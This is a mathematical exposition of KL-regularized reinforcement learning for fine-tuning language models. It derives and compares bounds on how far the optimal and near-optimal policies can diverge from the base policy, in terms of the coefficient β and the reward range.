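# How far the coefficient of KL-regularized reinforcement learning bounds divergence from the base policy

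## The penalized objective, its coefficient and its optimum

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a probabilistic model to produce outputs that score higher on a chosen reward, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. It is best known for fine-tuning language models. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and trains it to maximize the average reward minus a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the original's. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular regularizer, present in most implementations as of 2026.

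A larger β should keep the trained model closer to the original. We need some definitions to determine mathematically whether β also guarantees a maximum distance.

### Policies, rewards and divergence

A policy π gives a probability π(y|x) to every output y, given a prompt x. A language model is a policy in this sense. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this setup, with the example of an article as the prompt and a 100-word summary as the output.

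The penalty measures divergence from the base policy π0, which many papers call the reference policy. The base policy is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

The reward r(x, y) is a real number for each prompt x and output y. It can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which of several texts a person would prefer, or from a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward range R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards among the outputs that the base policy can produce. For the checker, R is 1 unless the base policy is always right or always wrong.

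Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy that maximized only the average reward would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If the reward is imperfect, the policy may also drift toward texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is the danger Ziegler's group had in mind.

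The KL divergence puts a number on the wandering. For a single prompt it is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y)),

with the sum running over all outputs y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the pointwise ratio, and the divergence is the average of its logarithm over the outputs of π. Take a model that answers a question with "yes" or "no". The base policy gives each answer probability 0.5, and after training the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

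KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value, to 0.511 nats in the same example. It is infinite if π can produce something that π0 cannot. Because it is an average, it can be small even when the pointwise ratio is very large on some rare output. A limit on the ratio for every output is therefore a stronger guarantee than a limit on the divergence.

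### The objective and its solution

The regularized objective puts the pieces together:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E_π[r] is the expected reward under π. The coefficient β works as a price, in units of reward per nat. In practice Ziegler's group subtract β·log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled output and hand the result to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The average of this modified reward is J.

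Unlike most objectives in machine learning, J has an exact maximizer that one can write down. It is the tilted optimum

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

in which the partition function Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy, makes the probabilities sum to one. High-reward outputs gain probability and low-reward outputs lose it, but an output that the base policy never produces stays at zero, which is why R can ignore such outputs.

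To see that π* is the maximizer, take any other policy π and work out its divergence from π*. The logarithm of π*(y) is log π0(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, so

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[r]/β + log Z.

The first two terms on the right equal −J(π)/β. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π = π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so π* is the unique maximizer and the maximum value is β·log Z. This argument relies on KL divergence being nonnegative, which follows from averaging the inequality log t ≤ t − 1 over π, with t = π*(y)/π(y).

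The argument also requires Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026) states this condition in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and notes that it holds whenever there are finitely many outputs or the reward has an upper bound.

The same identity measures failure. Let the shortfall ε be J(π*) − J(π), the amount by which a policy misses the best value of the objective. Then

ε = β·KL(π‖π*).

In the yes-or-no example, if "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0, and β = 0.5, then the tilted optimum assigns "yes" a probability of 0.881.

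| Probability of "yes" | Expected reward | KL from π0 | J | Shortfall ε | KL from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (base policy) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.217 | 0.434 |
| 0.881 (tilted optimum) | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.716 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.063 | 0.127 |

The shortfall in each row is half the divergence from π* because β = 0.5. The policy at 0.9 has almost exactly the optimal value of J, yet its divergence from the base policy is about 12 percent higher than that of the optimum. The shortfall determines a policy's divergence from π* but not its divergence from π0, because KL divergences do not add up along a path the way distances do.

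A neural network may be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses the identity to show that, among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest J is still the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), so this is the policy training aims for. A real model's shortfall therefore has two parts, one from training that stopped early or went wrong and one from the limits of the network, and more training removes only the first.

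With many prompts, the objective is the average of J over them, as in Tomihari and Sato's *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), where the optimum has a separate partition function Z(x) for each prompt. The training method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the formula for π*, and a lemma in the paper shows that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. So only the range of rewards among answers to the same prompt matters. For example, if every answer to a hard question scores −10 and every answer to an easy one scores +10, changing the policy cannot raise the reward, and π* equals π0.

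### Where the formula comes from

The formula is much older than language models. Probability theorists know it as the Gibbs variational principle, by which log Z is the largest value that E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π0) can take. A survey, *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022), traces its use in control theory to work by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains Todorov's version, in which a controller directly chooses how a system moves from state to state, with a penalty that includes the KL divergence from how the system would move without control. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) recast problems of this kind as statistical inference. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to neural networks that generate melodies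 and molecules, and Ziegler's group then applied it to language models with human feedback. According to Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Ziegler's group mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it, and their own paper supplied a proof. The Bayesian paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, from the same year, reads π0 as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence and π* as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole trajectory. In the note on exponential families, Dymetman judges that language-model researchers largely rediscovered these results independently.

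### Why a bound from β alone is attractive

The usual way to measure a trained model's divergence from the base model is to sample texts from the trained model, compute each text's log-probability under both models, and average the differences (Lambert). This can be done only after training, and it requires access to the probabilities that both models assign, so the text alone is not enough.

The divergence of the optimum also has an exact formula. Since log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z,

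KL(π*‖π0) = E_π*[r]/β − log Z.

But Z is a sum over every text the base policy could write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive.

The range bound, KL(π*‖π0) ≤ R/β, avoids both difficulties. A developer who knows the range of the reward can compute it before training, without knowing the probability of any output. One could use it to choose a β that keeps the optimum's divergence under a given limit, or to check somebody else's training configuration against such a limit. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every base policy and every reward with the given range. In the yes-or-no example, the bound is 2 nats, while the optimum's divergence is 0.328.

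Ziegler and colleagues report that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. The optimum is unique for a fixed reward and base policy, so either the reward differed between these runs or at most one of them reached π*. To make their models comparable, in some experiments they used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 percent per update. β is then partly a result of training, so it can't be used to calculate a bound on the divergence beforehand.

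### Reward scale and notation

β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. The tilted optimum depends on r and β only through the quotient r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. A reward that runs from 0 to 1 with β = 0.1 gives the same range bound, 10 nats, as a reward that runs from −5 to 5 with β = 1. Jaques and colleagues use an equivalent rescaled objective, E[r]/c − KL, where the constant c plays the role of β. Multiplying both r and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged but multiplies J and every shortfall ε by ten. The ratio ε/β, which equals KL(π‖π*), stays the same.

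Some developers normalize the reward to set its scale. Ziegler's group shift and rescale the reward model so that its scores have mean 0 and variance 1 on outputs of the base policy. This makes values of β easier to compare across reward models, but it doesn't set the range of the reward. Suppose a reward takes only two values and the base policy earns the higher one once in 10,000 outputs. With variance 1, the gap between the two values is about 100, and at β = 0.1 the range bound is roughly 1,000 nats.

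Papers use β for different quantities and different letters for the same quantity. In what follows, β always multiplies the KL divergence. Lambert writes this coefficient as λ with a subscript in some places and as β in others. Dymetman's note on exponential families uses λ for 1/β. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) puts a coefficient α on the cost and none on the divergence, so its α also corresponds to 1/β, and a large α means weak regularization. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), β is an exponent inside a modified penalty, which shrinks the penalty on tokens where the model's confidence is low. Values from 10 to 500 worked well there, but dividing a reward range by such a value would give a small, meaningless number.

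### What the bound takes for granted

The range bound applies to π*, for a reward of finite range, under the objective J. Real training can depart from each of these conditions. It stops at some policy other than π*. The reward may have no upper limit, and then much depends on whether it is heavy-tailed, meaning that its upper tail under the base policy falls more slowly than every exponential, or light-tailed, which covers all other cases. A task may consist of many steps, each with its own reward, or a developer may train in rounds, using the result of each round as the base policy for the next. The algorithm may also optimize an objective that only resembles J. Which of these assumptions does the range bound need, and how much of it still holds when each one fails?

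## Proofs for the exact optimum when the reward is bounded

The short proof of the range bound also proves a stronger statement about individual outputs. A little calculus then gives bounds on the divergence that are often much smaller than R/β. Here R = M − m, where m and M are the lowest and highest rewards in the range.

### The ratio for a single output

The starting point is the formula for the log-ratio at the optimum,

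log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Every value of exp(r/β) lies between exp(m/β) and exp(M/β), and so does the average Z. Both terms on the right, r(y)/β and log Z, therefore lie between m/β and M/β. Two numbers in an interval of length R/β differ by at most R/β, so

−R/β ≤ log(π*(y)/π0(y)) ≤ R/β

for every output y. This is the pointwise bound. The divergence KL(π*‖π0) is the average of the middle quantity over outputs of π*, so it is at most R/β as well, which proves the range bound.

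*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states the pointwise bound as a lemma for rewards between 0 and 1, where the ratio lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). The paper uses the lemma to analyze a learner that estimates people's preferences from pairwise comparisons and always samples from the optimal policy for its latest estimate, with no added incentive to explore. Such a policy gives each output at least exp(−1/β) times its base probability, so the learner never stops sampling any output that the base policy can produce. The paper's bound on the learner's accumulated loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it contains the factor exp(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) has a factor exp(R/β) in its general guarantee for learners that observe noisy rewards directly,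 but removes it for learners that use deliberately optimistic reward estimates or estimates drawn at random from a posterior.

The lemma of Wu and colleagues also covers a form of preference training without a reward function. Two policies compete, and each is scored by the probability that a person prefers its output to its opponent's, with a KL penalty on both. At equilibrium, both policies are the same tilt of π0, with the reward replaced by an output's probability of beating the equilibrium policy. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so R is at most 1 without any assumption about a reward model.

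If rewards have absolute value at most B, their range R is at most 2B and the ratio lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives the bound in this form for output spaces that may be infinite or continuous. (Kang uses β for the constant exp(2B/β).) The bound implies that π* and π0 assign probability zero to exactly the same sets of outputs. Kang then shifts each reward so that its average under the base policy is zero, which can double its largest absolute value to 2B. A bound computed from this new absolute value would have 4B/β in the exponent. It is better to compute the bound from R, because the shift does not change the range.

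The two ends of the pointwise bound cannot both be tight. The highest and lowest values of log(π*/π0) differ by exactly R/β, because log Z cancels. Zero lies between them, because π*/π0 averages to 1 under the base policy. If the probability of the highest-reward outputs rises by nearly the full factor exp(R/β), the lowest-reward outputs therefore keep almost all of their probability.

That observation bounds how much the probability of any set of outputs E can change, where E could be all texts that contain a certain kind of error. The tilt multiplies the probability of E by at most exp(M/β)/Z and the probability of everything else by at least exp(m/β)/Z. The odds of E therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(R/β), and by the same argument they shrink by no more than that factor. Suppose the base policy makes the error once in a million outputs. With R/β = 1, the optimal policy makes it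 at most 2.7 times in a million. With R/β = 10, the limit is about 2.2 percent, so the guarantee for rare outputs weakens quickly as β falls.

### The divergence and the gain in reward

The divergence of the optimum from the base policy is, as before, E_π*[r]/β − log Z. Averaging −log(π*/π0) over outputs of π0 gives the divergence in the other direction:

KL(π0‖π*) = log Z − E_π0[r]/β.

The partition function disappears from the sum of the two:

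KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*) = (E_π*[r] − E_π0[r])/β.

The numerator on the right is the gain in expected reward from the base policy to the optimum. Neither divergence can be negative, so KL(π*‖π0) is at most the gain divided by β, and the gain is at most R.

In the yes-or-no example with β = 0.5, the gain is 0.381 and the two divergences add up to 0.762 nats. The range bound is 1.238 nats higher, a difference of (R − gain)/β, because the base policy already answers "yes" half the time, so the expected reward cannot rise by a full unit.

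Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, give a shorter proof of the linear bound. If the lowest possible reward is 0, then Z is at least 1 and log Z is at least 0. Dropping log Z from the formula for KL(π*‖π0) and replacing the expected reward with its maximum, R, therefore gives the upper bound R/β. Their β is the inverse of the coefficient, so they write the bound as a product. They object that the bound does not depend on how the base policy distributes probability over high-reward outputs.

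A developer can use the gain to tighten the R/β bound before any training. The gain cannot exceed M − E_π0[r], the difference between the highest reward and the base policy's average, and the developer can estimate that average by sampling from the base model. If the base model already passes a checker 90 percent of the time, the bound becomes 0.1/β. At β = 0.1 that is 1 nat, compared with 10 nats from R/β.

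### A quadratic bound from the variance

When β is large compared with R, even the gain is small, and the linear bound is far too high. To see how the divergence grows, we can strengthen the tilt gradually from the base policy. Let t be the inverse of the coefficient, increasing from 0, where the tilted policy is the base policy, to 1/β, where it is π*. Let A(t) be the logarithm of the partition function at t. Dymetman recalls the standard fact that, for bounded rewards, the first derivative of A is the expected reward under the tilted policy and the second derivative is the variance V(t) of the reward under the same policy.

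The divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy is t·A′(t) − A(t). Its derivative is t·V(t), and it starts at zero, so

KL(π*‖π0) = ∫ t·V(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1/β.

A quantity confined to an interval of length R never lies more than R/2 from the midpoint, so its variance is at most R²/4. Putting R²/4 in place of V(t) gives

KL(π*‖π0) ≤ R²/(8β²).

The quadratic bound also follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the average of the exponential of a bounded quantity, when the lemma is applied to −r/β under π*. It is smaller than the linear bound R/β when R/β is below 8. At R/β = 1, it is 0.125 nats, an eighth of the linear bound.

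Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014) published a more general result in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*. They studied a controller that learns the cost of each state only after it has moved. To bound how much the optimal policy changes when the estimated cost changes, they compared two exponential tilts of the same base distribution. The divergence between the tilts is at most one eighth of the squared range of the difference between their exponents. When one exponent is zero, its tilt is the base policy, and the bound becomes R²/(8β²).

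The general version bounds how far errors in a reward model can move the optimum. Suppose two reward models disagree by at most 0.1 on every output. Their difference has a range of at most 0.2, so the two optima diverge by at most 0.5 nats with β = 0.1 and by at most 0.005 nats with β = 1. The individual rewards may have any range, even an infinite one, provided both optima exist.

*Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (Raginsky and Nedić, 2013) proves the same inequality for people in a network who each have a default behavior and incur a penalty for deviating from it. It also shows that the total variation between π* and π0, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, is at most R/(4β). With R/β = 0.4, the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most 10 percentage points. When R/β is above 4, this bound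 exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the change, but the odds argument still limits it to tanh(R/(4β)), which is always below 1.

A single extreme output can inflate the range. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh instead use averages of squared differences between rewards. The inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, valid for x ≥ 0, gives a bound of this type on the divergence from the base policy, KL(π*‖π0) ≤ E_π*[(r − m)²]/(2β²). This bound is far below R²/(8β²) if high rewards remain rare even after training. Unlike the range, the average depends on π*, so a developer cannot compute it without information about the optimum.

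### The sharp bound

A convexity argument gives the exact maximum of KL(π*‖π0) for a given R/β, which is tighter than the bounds R/β and R²/(8β²). Let u(y) = π*(y)/π0(y). Its lowest value is a = exp(m/β)/Z and its highest is b = exp(M/β)/Z, so b = a·exp(R/β). Its average under the base policy is 1, because the probabilities of π* sum to one. KL(π*‖π0) is the average of u·log u under the base policy.

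The function u·log u is convex, so between a and b its graph lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Since u averages to 1, the average of u·log u is at most the height of that line at 1:

KL(π*‖π0) ≤ [(b − 1)·a·log a + (1 − a)·b·log b]/(b − a).

Replacing b by a·exp(R/β) simplifies the right-hand side to

log a + (1 − a)·A, where A = (R/β)/(1 − exp(−R/β)).

The number a depends on the base policy, so a bound in terms of R/β alone has to allow for the worst value of a. The derivative of the expression with respect to a is 1/a − A, which is positive below a = 1/A and negative above it. The maximum is therefore at a = 1/A, and

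KL(π*‖π0) ≤ A − 1 − log A.

Some reward and base policy reach this value. The straight line and the curve meet only at the endpoints, so equality requires that u, and hence the reward, take exactly two values. It also requires a = 1/A, which holds when the base policy receives the higher reward with probability (A − 1)/(exp(R/β) − 1). For R/β = 10, A is just over 10 and the sharp bound is 6.70 nats, compared with 10 from the linear bound and 12.5 from the quadratic one. In this worst case, the base policy receives the higher reward about once in 2,450 outputs, and the optimum receives it 90 percent of the time.

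| R/β | Linear bound | Quadratic bound | Sharp bound | Base probability of the higher reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.125 | 2.42 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.92 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 6.70 | 0.00041 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 16.0 | 0.00000004 |

For small R/β, the sharp bound is almost equal to the quadratic one, so the 8 in the denominator cannot be larger. For large R/β, the sharp bound is close to R/β − 1 − log(R/β). The linear bound overstates the worst case there by only a few nats, and no fixed fraction of R/β, such as half, could replace it. The same maximum applies to KL(π0‖π*), since the base policy is a tilt of π* with the sign of the reward reversed.

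When the reward takes two values, the divergence is large only if the higher one is rare under the base policy π0 and common under the optimum π*. At R/β = 10, if π0 earns the higher reward half the time, there is little left to gain, and the divergence is 0.69 nats. If π0 earns it once in a million outputs, π* multiplies the odds by 22,000 but still earns it only about 2 percent of the time, and the divergence is 0.19 nats. The probability under π0 that maximizes the divergence shrinks as R/β grows, and at R/β = 20 it is about 1 in 26 million. A developer who knows that the model already succeeds much more often than that can prove a tighter bound than any based on R/β alone.

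### What happens as β falls

Lowering β extends the integral for the divergence to larger t, and t·V(t) is positive unless the reward is constant, so KL(π*‖π0) rises strictly as β falls. The expected reward under π* rises too, since its derivative with respect to t is V(t).

The divergence need not rise forever. Let p be the base probability of the set of outputs with the highest reward M. All outputs in this set have the same pointwise ratio, exp(M/β)/Z, and no other output has a higher one. The probability of the set under π* is p times this ratio, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1/p. It follows that π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ 1/p for every output, and therefore

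KL(π*‖π0) ≤ log(1/p) for every β.

As β approaches zero, π* puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, as Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh also note. It keeps those outputs in the same proportions as the base policy, so its limit is the base policy conditioned on the highest reward, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The divergence of this limit from π0 is exactly log(1/p). The divergence of π* approaches log(1/p) but does not reach it at any positive β, unless the reward is constant.

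A pass/fail reward makes the whole path easy to calculate. With a checker's reward of 1 or 0, Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β), and the optimum's success rate is

μ = p·exp(1/β)/Z.

The divergence equals that between two biased coins with heads probabilities μ and p, which is μ·log(μ/p) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)). For a base policy that answers correctly 1 percent of the time, these formulas give the following values.

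| β | Success rate of π* | KL(π*‖π0) | Sharp bound | R/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0097 | 0.123 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.474 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 2.09 | 2.42 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 6.70 | 10 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 4.61 | 94.4 | 100 |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 4.61 | 992 | 1,000 |

Most of the increase in divergence happens as β falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Below 0.1, the expected reward is already close to its maximum, and the divergence can rise by only another 0.05 nats before it reaches its cap of log(1/0.01) = 4.61. At β = 0.001 the range bound allows 1,000 nats, more than 200 times the true value. The cap, log(1/p), is smaller than R/β whenever β is below R/log(1/p), which is 0.22 here. When β is very small, the divergence of the optimum therefore depends almost entirely on the base policy's success rate.

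Dymetman uses the same formulas to argue that developers should choose a target success rate and derive β from it. Solving for the coefficient gives

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p).

A success rate of 90 percent requires β = 0.455 if the base policy's success rate p is 50 percent, about 0.23 if p is 10 percent, and about 0.147 if p is 1 percent. In the last case, the optimum has a divergence of 3.82 nats, the smallest possible for any policy with a success rate of at least 90 percent. A developer with an estimate of p can thus calculate the optimum's divergence exactly instead of relying on a bound. Dymetman suggests estimating p by running the checker on a batch of base-model samples. The cap of log(1/p) applies only to the optimum. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has a divergence equal to the logarithm of one over that answer's base probability, which may be much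 larger.

For rewards with many possible values, log(1/p) is often too large to be a useful bound. A reward model may give its highest score to a single text. If that text has 200 tokens and the base model's probability for each is about exp(−2), then log(1/p) is 400 nats. With infinitely many outputs, there may be no best one. For example, the rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, so their range is 1/2, but none of them is the highest. Dymetman notes that the limiting divergence is finite only when some output attains the top reward. Otherwise the divergence grows without limit as β falls, even though the reward is bounded.

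A slight change to the proof covers these cases. Let p_δ be the base probability of earning a reward of at least M − δ. These outputs alone make Z at least p_δ·exp((M − δ)/β), so the pointwise ratio is at most exp(δ/β)/p_δ, and

KL(π*‖π0) ≤ log(1/p_δ) + δ/β for every δ from 0 to R.

Setting δ = 0 gives the cap log(1/p), and setting δ = R recovers the range bound. Intermediate values of δ can give a much tighter bound than either. For example, if the reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy, then p_δ = δ, and the best choice is δ = β, which gives log(1/β) + 1. At β = 0.001 this is 7.9 nats, while R/β is 1,000 and the cap is infinite. The true divergence is 5.9 nats. To use this bound, a developer needs to know how often the base model comes within δ of the top reward, which they can estimate by sampling if such outputs aren't too rare.

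With many prompts, these bounds apply to each prompt separately, using that prompt's own range and p, and the overall divergence is at most the average of the bounds. For example, with a pass/fail reward at β = 0.1, a prompt that the base model never solves or always solves contributes nothing. A prompt that it solves half the time contributes at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. For a prompt that it solves once in a million attempts, the cap is 13.8 nats, but the sharp bound is lower, at 6.70 nats.

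## Proofs for policies that fall short of the optimum

The proofs so far rely on the formula for π*, but a real training run ends at some other policy. The range bound can be proved without the formula, and it holds for every policy whose J is at least that of the base policy. Most of the finer results hold only at the optimum.

### Comparison with the base policy

The base policy has zero divergence from itself, so J(π0) is simply its expected reward. If J(π) is at least J(π0), then

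E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0) ≥ E_π0[r],

and therefore

KL(π‖π0) ≤ (E_π[r] − E_π0[r])/β ≤ R/β.

J subtracts β for each nat of divergence from the base policy, and the gain in reward cannot exceed R. Any policy that diverges from the base by more than R/β nats therefore has a lower J than the model had before training.

If J(π) is lower than J(π0) by δ, the same rearrangement gives KL(π‖π0) ≤ (R + δ)/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a δ of 0.05 raises the bound from 10 nats to 10.5. A small δ therefore loosens the bound only slightly, but δ has no upper limit. A policy that always writes one text of base probability exp(−400) has a divergence of 400 nats, and at β = 0.1 its penalty is 40 times the reward range of 1.

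Unlike the optimum, a policy that only matches the base policy on J can have a divergence very close to R/β. Take R = 1 and β = 0.1 again, and a base policy that passes a checker once in 22,000 attempts. Let π be the base policy conditioned on passing. Its divergence is log 22,000, or 9.999 nats, and its J is about 0.0001, just above the base policy's 0.00005. The optimum for the same base policy passes half the time and has a divergence of only 4.31 nats. The sharp bound on the optimum's divergence is 6.70 nats for R/β = 10, so it does not extend to policies like π.

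A quadratic bound does survive, with a larger constant. By Pinsker's inequality, if π has divergence K from π0, then the two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs differ by at most √(K/2). The gain in reward is then at most R·√(K/2). Since K is at most the gain divided by β, it follows that

KL(π‖π0) ≤ R²/(2β²).

This bound is smaller than R/β when R/β is below 2, and it is four times the quadratic bound for the optimum. The factor of four cannot be much smaller, because when R/β is small, tilting the base policy twice as strongly as π* does brings J back to about J(π0) and roughly quadruples the divergence.

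A developer who knows the shortfall ε can often prove more. The log-ratio log(π/π0) is the sum of log(π/π*) and log(π*/π0). Averaging over outputs of π, and using ε = β·KL(π‖π*), gives

KL(π‖π0) = ε/β + E_π[log(π*/π0)].

The last term is at most the largest log-ratio at the optimum, which is bounded by both R/β and log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of getting the highest reward. If the base model passes a checker 1 percent of the time and β = 0.01, the comparison argument alone gives a bound of 99 nats. If the shortfall is also at most 0.01, the bound falls to 1 + 4.61 = 5.61 nats.

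### The lemma of Song and colleagues

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the range bound for language models trained on human preferences. Lemma 4.1 assumes a learned reward model whose scores lie between −R′ and R′. If a policy exactly maximizes the regularized objective for that reward model, its divergence from the base policy, averaged over prompts, is at most 2R′/β.

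The proof substitutes the formula for the tilted optimum and then uses the inequality log Z ≥ E_π0[r]/β. Since J(π*) = β·log Z and J(π0) = E_π0[r], this inequality is equivalent to J(π*) ≥ J(π0). The proof covers only the exact optimum, but the comparison argument extends its conclusion to every policy π with J(π) ≥ J(π0).

Song and colleagues justify the limit R′ by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during training. Clipping enforces a limit, but rescaling rewards to a variance of 1 can leave them unbounded.

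The paper uses the lemma in two ways, first to prove a guarantee about imperfect reward models. Suppose a reward model has mean squared error e on the base policy's outputs. Its error on the trained policy's outputs may be larger by a factor of up to the pointwise ratio. By the lemma, the trained policy is within 2R′/β nats of the base, so it is enough to assume that no policy within this divergence has a pointwise ratio above some constant C. Under that assumption, the trained policy's shortfall in people's true reward is at most of order C·√e.

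The lemma also supplies a constraint for HyPO, a training method that combines direct preference optimization on a fixed data set with a KL penalty on fresh samples from the model. Ideally, HyPO would keep the divergence below 2R′/β. Because R′ is usually unknown, Song and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and tune its weight, so the trained model may exceed this limit. In their summarization experiments with 1.4-billion-parameter models, the penalty lowered the divergence by about 40 percent.

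### Training procedures that preserve the condition

Gradient ascent on the exact J with small enough steps never lowers J, so a run that starts at the base policy satisfies J(π) ≥ J(π0) at every checkpoint. The bound R/β therefore applies even if the run stops early or converges to a local maximum far from π*.

The best policy in a restricted class also satisfies the condition if the class contains the base policy, since the base policy is then one of the candidates. In one experiment, Song and colleagues train only the last four layers of a chat model. Leaving those layers unchanged reproduces the starting model, so under a restriction of this kind the bound still holds for the best available policy, however far that policy is from π*.

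One idealized procedure preserves the pointwise bound as well. Suppose that each update multiplies the probability of every output y by

exp(η·(r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)))),

with a step size η of at most 1/β, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is a form of mirror ascent. If it starts at π0, every later policy is proportional to π0·exp(s·r) for some number s. Each step changes s to s + η·(1 − βs), so s rises from 0 toward 1/β without passing it. Every checkpoint is therefore the exact optimum for a larger coefficient, 1/s, and everything in the previous section applies to it. A neural network can't make such updates exactly, because changing its weights to raise the probability of one text also changes the probabilities of many others.

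In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled outputs and takes steps of finite size. Such a step can lower J, and several in a row can take it below J(π0). The further J has risen, the more it can drop before this happens, but the rise can never exceed J(π*) − J(π0), which equals β·KL(π0‖π*). With β = 0.1 and a checker that the base model passes once in a million attempts, this maximum is only 0.002. On very hard tasks, a small drop in J can therefore take even a run that has reached the optimum below J(π0).

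### Single outputs

The optimal policy π* raises no output's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β), but a nearly optimal policy can far exceed this limit. If R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is exp(20), or about 485 million. Suppose a text y has base probability exp(−500), as a 250-token text does if the base model gives each token a probability of exp(−2). Suppose also that a policy π follows π* 99.62 percent of the time and writes y the other 0.38 percent.

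The divergence of π from π* is about 0.0038 times log(1/π*(y)), minus a small correction. The logarithm is between 480 and 520, because π*(y) is within a factor of exp(20) of the base probability of y. The divergence is therefore less than 2 nats, and the shortfall is less than 0.1. Yet y is about exp(494) times as likely under π as under the base policy.

This policy can easily pass the comparison with the base. If the base policy passes a checker 1 percent of the time, its J is 0.01, the optimum's is 0.77, and π's is at least 0.67. J changes little because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio, weighted by how often π writes y. In Song and colleagues' formula for the same problem, a policy with divergence K can have a ratio as large as exp(K/π(y)) on an output y, so the ratio can be larger when the policy produces y less often.

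The loss matters most for rare errors. In the previous section's example, R/β = 1 and the base policy makes an error once in a million outputs, so the optimum makes it at most 2.7 times in a million. If the base policy earns the higher of two rewards 42 percent of the time, a policy that only has to match it on J can make the error in 1.3 percent of its outputs. This is possible even if the error always earns the lower reward, because the improvement on the other outputs offsets the penalty.

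For a policy π with a known shortfall ε, Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker replacement for the pointwise bound. The probability of any set of outputs under π differs from its probability under π* by at most √(ε/(2β)). For this bound to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the shortfall must be no more than 0.0002·β. At β = 0.05 that is 0.00001 units of reward, which is too small to measure from a modest number of samples.

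### Averages over prompts

The bounds for the optimum hold for each prompt separately, but the comparison argument bounds only the average divergence over prompts. For example, the average is 20 nats if the divergence is 2,000 nats on a prompt that makes up 1 percent of the training set and zero on all the others.

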